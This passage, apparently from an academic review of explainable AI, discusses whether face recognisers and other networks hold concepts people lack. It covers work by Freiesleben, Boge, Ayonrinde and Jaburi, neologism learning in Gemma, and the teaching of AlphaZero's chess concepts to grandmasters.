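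Retraining has the same limit. AligNet training changes ViT-B's weights and similarity structure, so an explanation of the retrained model may not be true of the original.

### Whether agreement would make recognisers less accurate

The alternative is to replace the recogniser with one that judges similarity as people do, but how alike two faces look doesn't always show whether they belong to the same person. Hair length was the most important attribute when people judged faces from their own group, and a recogniser that gave it as much weight would be more likely to reject someone after a haircut.

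A model sometimes cannot both rank similarity as people do and match faces correctly. Suppose people rate two photographs of the same man, from different photo shoots, at 4 out of 10 for similarity, and photographs of two different men at 6. A model that ranks these pairs as people do must give the two different men the higher score, so any threshold that accepts the genuine match will also accept the false one. On the difficult pairs that Hancock and colleagues used, the best system was far more accurate than people, so it would lose much of that advantage if it copied people's judgements of such pairs.

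Copying only human judgements about pairs of different people need not have this drawback. In the invented comparison from the section on face recognition, the model ranked three such pairs in the opposite order from human judges. Swapping the highest and lowest scores would put the pairs in the human order, and all three would still fall far below the threshold for a match. The margin might be smaller for real lookalikes, because training would move them closer together, and a false match would then be more likely when a photograph is poor.

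The experiments with objects are evidence that the risk is real. The correction fitted only to human choices lowered CLIP's accuracy by 20 points, and the linear correction of ViT-B improved its agreement with people on broad differences but reduced it within categories. Face recognition depends on small differences within a single category, so a recogniser might be especially vulnerable. The version that preserved close neighbours avoided the large loss, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure how accurately AlignFace recognises people, so its 87% agreement doesn't show whether the same remedy would work for faces. A direct test would be to retrain a recogniser on human judgements and compare its missed matches before and after, at the same rate of false matches.

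Even if the retrained recogniser lost no accuracy, its explanations would apply only to its own decisions. Someone the old system had wrongly matched would still need an explanation based on that system's scores.

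## When no existing word fits the model's category

People can learn a model's category instead of retraining the model to fit the categories they already have. Suppose a face recogniser does respond to the nameless mixture of nose width, shadow and camera angle mentioned earlier. Any existing label, such as "wide nose", would then be wrong for some photographs. Someone could coin a word for the mixture, but it would explain a match only to people who had learned to recognise the mixture.

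### Why models may have categories that people lack

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore grows over time, and now includes the concept of a smartphone, which nobody had a hundred years ago.

Freiesleben gives the example of a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use the shape that makes something a sweater, or other cues people notice, such as shoelaces. It could use an accident of the dataset, such as the background. Or it could use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore. The texture matters most here because a network that relies on it will usually be right, but for a reason people don't have in mind. He cites a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that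 networks do learn such features. He also argues that networks can't be relying only on accidents, because engineers successfully reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, explain why we might expect this difference. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate about the world, but training did not require these models to communicate. People also use the same concepts for many different tasks, whereas a classifier has one task and can often solve it with a shortcut.

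The argument is stronger for a model's internal patterns than for its answers, because training ties only the answers to the annotators' words. But even without communication, working on the same problem may lead people and machines to some of the same categories. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its internal numbers. As with any readout, accurate prediction doesn't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts.

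Freiesleben also doubts that networks store human concepts in single units. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected category by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. He would accept that a unit represents a concept only if it is active in the right cases and removing it disrupts the predictions that depend on the concept. These two conditions correspond roughly to match and use. Coining a word for a machine category raises the same difficulty, because a word for whatever activates a single unit may describe a fragment of the category, or parts of several.

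### Success that researchers can't follow

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) starts from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer for cues. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on features that won't hold up elsewhere. In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem, the features do hold up, but people have no concept of them and so can't understand why the network succeeds.

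A network called SciNet learned to predict the position of a swinging pendulum. It had to compress its data into three numbers. One followed the pendulum's damping, another followed the spring constant in its equation of motion, and the third was barely active. Nobody had given the network either concept, but the researchers could recognise the two quantities only because they already knew what to plot the numbers against. If one of the numbers had followed a quantity that physics hasn't defined yet, the same graph would have shown a meaningless scatter.

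Boge credits networks with "functional concept proxies" rather than strange concepts of their own. These are internal structures that function like a concept within a task but fail in ways a real concept wouldn't. For example, a little noise can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. He compares this to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive because of a little make-up. We would hardly say the officer had an alien concept of the fugitive.

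As with the thermostat, an explanation can be sound whether or not we say the system has a concept. Boge's argument is more useful as a warning that a new word may describe the structure well on ordinary photographs but fail when the photographs are changed in ways people can't see. He presents this problem as likely to arise but not inevitable, and his detailed examples concern quantities that physicists already understood.

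### Unfamiliar and untranslatable categories

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate machine concepts that people don't yet understand from those they can't understand. People may come to understand many of the first kind with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* only for concepts that can't effectively be translated into human terms.

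Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through the causes inside it, can succeed only if few or no alien concepts are vital to what networks do. They call the conjecture that this condition holds the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to a system's behaviour, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within a certain "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define. They acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the conjecture.

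The conjecture is hard to test as it stands, because when researchers fail to translate a feature, it may be alien, or they may not have found the right explanation yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" in the weak form by the share of variation explained. But as the zebra score showed earlier, a small part of an embedding's variation can decide the answer, so a model could be 95% understandable by this measure while the remaining 5% determined which faces matched.

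Strong optimism is also a claim about people who have plenty of time, memory devices and other tools. An examiner reading a one-line explanation of a face match has none of these, so a category that is understandable in principle can still be useless in the explanation.

### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words, or *neologisms*, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. It compares these words to chess terms such as "fork" and "pin", which players developed because discussing games without them would take too long.

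Hewitt and colleagues largely concede that a longer description in ordinary words may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would be cumbersome. Someone who had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house" could not easily form the word "houseboat". Their conclusion is therefore weaker than their title, because they have argued only that existing words are inconvenient for machine concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's alien concepts, by contrast, would be beyond any description.

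Hewitt and colleagues' other main argument is that familiar words make researchers careless. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity followed whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling what it detects "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would have reminded everyone that it probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody had yet discovered. That is a good reason to use a provisional label, but not to coin a word for every difference, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that a useful word has to ignore detail. A new word is worth learning when the best existing word leads people to wrong predictions often enough to matter.

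### Teaching a new word to a language model

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the idea with language models, which represent each word in their vocabulary by an embedding. They add a new word w with its own embedding E_w and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The training data consist of prompts x that contain the new word, each with a response y_c that fits the intended meaning and a response y_r that doesn't. Training then looks for the embedding that minimises

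average of L(x, y_c, y_r),

where the loss L is low if the model prefers the fitting response. Because only E_w changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In one experiment, the new word stood for variety, and the model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it found the number within 100 tries only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and it succeeded far more often.

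That word conveyed a human concept to a machine. Another experiment tested the opposite direction, which is the one that matters for explanation. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained the new word's embedding on the best and worst of each set. Gemma then gave its own answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when prompts asked for a response that was "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. The answers also gave the researchers some idea of Gemma's standards. A high-scoring recipe was effusive, and the lowest scores often went to refusals. But "effusive" and "refusal" are existing words, so people didn't need a new one to describe what they learned from this experiment.

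The follow-up, by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven kinds of response on 2,100 examples each, using a small version of Gemma. To check the model's description of a word, they put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. If b is the model's usual score for, say, the number of sentences, t is the score of the training examples and x is the score with the new prompt, the result is

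(x − b) / (t − b).

A result of 100% means that the prompt changed the responses as much as the training examples differed from the usual ones.

| Intended responses | New word | Model's description | Best single-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
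| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Boge expected networks' accounts of features we don't understand to sound like nonsense. Most of these descriptions worked well, but that is little evidence against this, because the researchers chose categories people already have. The description also failed for the frequent use of "like", though that is about the simplest of the seven categories to state in English.

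Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on a model, so it can't show whether the description will transfer to a human reader. Asked for synonyms of a new word it had learned from one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. It passes the evaluation in both models, but a person who read that a response was short because it was a "lack answer" would learn nothing.

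The method also can't be applied directly to a typical face recogniser, which accepts only photographs as input, not words. Researchers would have to attach a new word to a pattern inside the recogniser and use examples to teach people what the word means.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess players learned machine concepts from examples in a study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), published in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The researchers deliberately coined no words for the concepts and relied on the players' ability to generalise from chess positions.

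AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when it prefers one line of play to another, some concept accounts for the choice, and that a direction v in the network's internal space represents this concept. If z_t⁺ is the network's list of internal numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the list after t moves of a rejected one, they looked for the v that minimises

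Σ |v_i|, such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t.

The sum keeps most entries of v at or near zero, which makes the concept as simple as possible. In practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin, because otherwise a v of all zeros would qualify. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero avoids. The researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero ranked different moves as best, in order to find difficult material.

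Schut and colleagues had many candidate concepts, some familiar and others specific to a single position. They filtered them by teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They trained this student on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. To separate the concept's effect from general improvement, they compared the student with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

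A second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each v from the internal numbers AlphaZero produces for human games, and then from those it produces for its own games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer fit, which removed a further 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty test measures how AlphaZero represents human games, not what the players were thinking, so it could count an idea as new even if grandmasters know it well but rarely have occasion to play it.

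The human learners were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Much like the student network, they solved positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were tested again. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that all four players found more of AlphaZero's moves after the teaching than before, and that their comments showed an understanding of its plans.

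This is good evidence that people can learn something new from a machine, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts. The study compared each player's later score with that player's earlier one, and four people are too few to show how often such teaching would work. The student networks also improved somewhat on random positions after learning a single concept, so the grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style. And because AlphaZero's move is usually strong, a champion can sometimes find it by calculation without having the concept.

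The result also provides little evidence about the 97.6% of candidates that didn't pass, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned. That figure isn't the share of alien concepts, since many candidates were useless and a network learns very differently from a person.

### What would count as learning the category

Suppose researchers coin the word "tavic" for faces that activate a certain feature of a recogniser. If "tavic" just means "activates this feature", it meets the match condition by definition, and for the same reason "the feature was active because the face is tavic" explains nothing. The word becomes informative once people can tell whether a face is tavic without running the recogniser, and their judgements can then be wrong.

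Researchers can test whether people have learned a new word for a model's feature, such as "tavic", by checking whether they apply it to new faces as the recogniser does, but the result depends on which faces are chosen. Suppose the feature is active on wide noses and inactive on narrow ones in 180 out of 200 new photographs. Someone who thinks "tavic" just means "wide-nosed" will score 90%. If the researchers instead choose 100 faces so that the feature and "wide-nosed" disagree on half of them, the same person will score 50%, no better than guessing. Someone who guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a learner who scores 75% on these faces has evidently picked up something that "wide-nosed" leaves out.

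A new word may well be as imprecise as an old one, because people will extend "tavic" from the examples by their own sense of similarity, just as they do with "striped". The test can measure whether the new word leads to fewer mistakes than the old one.

Comparing the learners' mistakes shows whether they share them. Suppose two people each agree with the recogniser on 80% of faces. If their errors are independent, they will agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of faces. If they agree on 90%, either some faces are hard for everyone, or both people have learned the same category and it differs from the recogniser's. In the second case, they would have a new shared concept, since they could use the word and correct each other, but it would be the wrong one for explaining the model.

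Some categories may be too complex for people to learn, or may depend on details they can't see, such as invisible noise, however many examples they are shown. Researchers disagree about how common such categories are. Boge discusses experiments in which people could predict how a network would mislabel images designed to fool it, but he argues that the selection of images favoured this result. If a teaching experiment fails, that shows the word for the category can't yet be used in an explanation. It doesn't prove that people can't learn the category, because better examples might succeed.

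A word can also work only for a few specialists. "Tavic" would become a human concept by Freiesleben's definition as soon as one person could use it and communicate about it. Fodor's publicity requirement is only that many people be able to share a concept, and a successful course of examples would show that they can share this one. An explanation must meet a stricter standard, because the person receiving it has to know the word. If two examiners have learned "tavic", it may explain a match to them, but not to a suspect who hasn't learned it.

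A defence expert would need access to the recogniser to dispute the use of "tavic", because there is nothing else to check it against. Other specialist words are common in court, and a defendant can hire another specialist to dispute them. A second radiologist can check a claim about bone spurs against the patient's bones, and chick sexers can check their sorting when the birds grow up.

### A facial category that people learn from examples

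Faces are a promising subject for such an experiment, because people already recognise friends by features they can't describe. They might learn to recognise tavic faces the same way, without being able to define the word. Neither line of research above tested this, since Hewitt and colleagues taught words to language models, and Schut and colleagues taught chess. Colin and colleagues' test of localizability came closer, although it used photographs of objects. Its participants had only a few examples and no feedback, so it measured how clear a feature was at first sight, not whether people could learn it.

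FaceMINT and SCOUT already provide most of the tools for an experiment. Researchers would choose a feature that no description fits but that reappears when they retrain the autoencoder. One group of participants would sort photographs into tavic and not tavic, and see the recogniser's answer after each one. A second group would get the best available description in ordinary words. A third would train on an arbitrary direction in the embedding space, to show how much people can learn from any consistent set of answers. Researchers would test all three groups on people they hadn't seen before, including many faces about which the feature and the ordinary description disagree.

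If the first group did best, "tavic" would describe the feature better than existing words do, but the researchers would still need to show that the feature affects matches. They could edit the feature, make random edits for comparison as before, and ask participants to predict which matches would fail. Since SCOUT's edits rarely undid a match, people might learn to recognise tavic faces almost perfectly even though the word explains hardly any of the recogniser's decisions.
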